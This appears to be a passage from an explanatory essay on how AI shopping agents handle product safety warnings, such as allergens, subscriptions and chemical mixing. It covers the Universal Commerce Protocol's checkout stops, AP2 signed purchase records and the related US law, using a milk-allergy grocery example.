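Merchants can reasonably reply that the buyer chose to shop through software and that they may have no other way to reach the buyer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. It also treats an electronic record as received once it reaches the right system in a usable form, even if no one knows it is there.

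Those provisions help determine whether the buyer owes money for the jar, but not whether a safety warning served its purpose. Delivering the warning to a system may not satisfy a rule that requires a prominent notice to the consumer.

The merchant's argument would also fail in the original example, because the buyer's assistant never received the word "milk". The catalogue agent did, but it worked for the platform, so its knowledge wouldn't normally count as the buyer's. Even where a court accepts the argument, the ruling only determines who pays after the child has eaten the almond butter.

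### Stopping a checkout for a warning

The Universal Commerce Protocol separates showing a warning from stopping an order. Its sample checkout for nut butter contains an allergen disclosure, which has to appear on the screen, and an error for a missing email address. Only the error holds up the order, until the platform supplies the address.

A merchant that wants the buyer to stop and look must add a separate error message marked `requires_buyer_review`. This changes the checkout's status to `requires_escalation`, and the platform must then send the buyer to the merchant's page. The marker is for otherwise complete orders that need the buyer's authorization because of a policy or regulation. The specification's examples are high-value orders and first purchases, but an allergen could qualify if the merchant's policy covered it.

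A related marker, `requires_buyer_input`, is for information that the merchant can't collect through the protocol. A merchant could use it to ask whether anyone in the household has a food allergy. Companies could also agree on an extension that keeps an order incomplete until the buyer has acknowledged a particular warning. The protocol supports required steps like this, though its worked example is a check for student discount eligibility.

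Merchants will probably use these stops sparingly, because a buyer who has to leave the assistant for another page may give up. They would also be right not to stop every order that contains an allergen, since that would include most grocery orders. A stop makes more sense when the warning matches something the buyer has said or when important information is missing.

### What a signed purchase records

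AP2, the payment protocol described earlier, has two modes. They produce similar signed records but very different evidence about warnings:

| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the buyer approves | The final checkout | Limits on what the agent may buy |
| Who approves the final checkout | The buyer | The agent, using its own key |
| Are the warnings in the record? | Yes, if the merchant included them in the checkout | Yes, if the merchant included them in the checkout |
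| Evidence that the buyer saw them | Indirect: the approval screen received them | None |

A parent who won't be present for the purchase might approve "almond butter, under $15, from these two shops" on Monday. On Wednesday the agent finds a jar, and the merchant sends an allergen warning for milk. The agent signs the order, and the merchant checks that it meets the parent's limits. The record can prove that the merchant sent the warning and the agent accepted the order, but not that the parent knew about the milk, because the parent gave approval two days before the warning was sent.

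The claim that AP2's records are evidence of what the user "saw" is even weaker in this mode, because the user saw only the limits.

The limits could protect the child if they covered allergens. AP2's checkout limits include the permitted merchants and items, and companies can add new types if they specify the data format and checking procedure. A "no milk" limit could reject any product that contains milk or may contain traces of it, and send the order back to the parent if the allergen information is missing. The merchant's software would have to check the limit before accepting the order.

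That would require allergens in a form software can compare, but the Universal Commerce Protocol currently sends them as a sentence. It would also reveal the allergy to the merchant. AP2 reduces this problem by letting agents share only the limits relevant to an order, but an allergy is relevant to a food order.

### A basket of twenty products

A full grocery order makes the problem harder. Suppose the parent's basket has twenty products with seventeen warnings, plus one food whose allergen field is blank. Seventeen pop-ups would invite the parent to click through without reading. The assistant can instead collect the urgent questions into one pause and show the other warnings beside their products:

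| Products | Warning | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yogurt, milk chocolate | Contains milk | Pauses if the buyer has mentioned the milk allergy |
| Almond butter, granola | Possible traces of milk | Pauses if the buyer has mentioned the milk allergy |
| Spice mix | Blank field | Pauses if the buyer has mentioned any food allergy, and reports that the allergens are unknown |
| Six other foods | Other allergens | Shows each warning and groups them by allergen in a summary |
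| Coffee subscription | Renews every month | Always pauses |
| Toy | Small parts, not for children under 3 | Shows the warning, and pauses if the toy is for a child that young |
| Bleach, acidic descaler | Do not mix with certain other cleaners | Shows both warnings and adds a joint notice |
| Mug, lamp, extension cord | Proposition 65 notice | Shows each notice and groups them in the summary |
| Paper towels, notebook | None | Nothing |

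If the parent has mentioned the milk allergy, the assistant could use the pause to say, "Of the eleven foods, the yogurt and chocolate contain milk, and the almond butter and granola may contain traces. The spice mix has no allergen information. Which of these do you want to keep?" The assistant shouldn't delete the yogurt without asking, because it may be for someone else in the family.

If the parent hasn't mentioned any allergy, the assistant can ask, "Does anyone who will eat this food have an allergy?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and would have exposed the problem in the original example. If the parent doesn't answer, the assistant has no basis for choosing among the foods, so it should include all their allergens in the pause, grouped by allergen.

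The assistant needs to pause before buying the subscription regardless of the parent's allergies, because the US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a seller to get a customer's express informed consent before charging for an automatic renewal online. The assistant can ask about the subscription and the milk at the same time.

Together, the bleach and the descaler create a reason to warn that neither does alone, because mixing bleach with the acid in descaler releases chlorine gas. Many households safely own both, so the assistant needn't stop the purchase, but if it has both labels, it can name both products in one warning. The parent will need that information when cleaning, perhaps weeks later, so the labels on the bottles still matter.

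Ordinary code can do most of the grouping with the protocol's `code` and `path` fields. Matching the milk allergy is harder because the code has to search the sentence for "milk" and for names such as casein and whey. It will also flag "coconut milk", which isn't dairy. The search should still include doubtful cases, because a false alarm adds one unnecessary question, while a missed match could put the child in hospital. It should never rely on the product's title.

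Matching warnings to the buyer should change only their order, and the buyer should still see all of them. A parent who has told the assistant about a child's milk allergy may not have mentioned a visitor's wheat allergy. The assistant therefore needs to show all seventeen warnings in full beside their products, in the original wording, before the parent orders. In the summary at the top, it can state that it checked eleven foods for milk, found it named on four, didn't find it on six and had no information for one. The parent can then notice if the assistant checked for the wrong allergy or missed a food. The assistant shouldn't call the six foods "milk-free", because the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a food contains no milk.

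This display takes up a lot of a phone screen, and a smart speaker can't show it. A speaker could read out the urgent items, send the rest to the buyer's phone, and wait to place the order until the buyer has reviewed them.

If the parent is asleep when the agent shops, holding back only the urgent items (the milk products, the spice mix and the subscription) isn't enough, because twelve of the other fourteen products have warnings that nobody has seen. If the merchants marked the warnings on all twelve as disclosures, a strict reading of the Universal Commerce Protocol's display rules would let the agent order only the paper towels and the notebook.

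For repeat purchases, the parent could avoid this by reviewing the warnings once, while approving a list of exact products for future orders. The agent could then reorder a product as long as its warning was identical to the one the parent had seen, and ask the parent again if the merchant changed any of the wording. It is unsettled whether that earlier display would satisfy the protocol, or a law that requires a warning before each sale.
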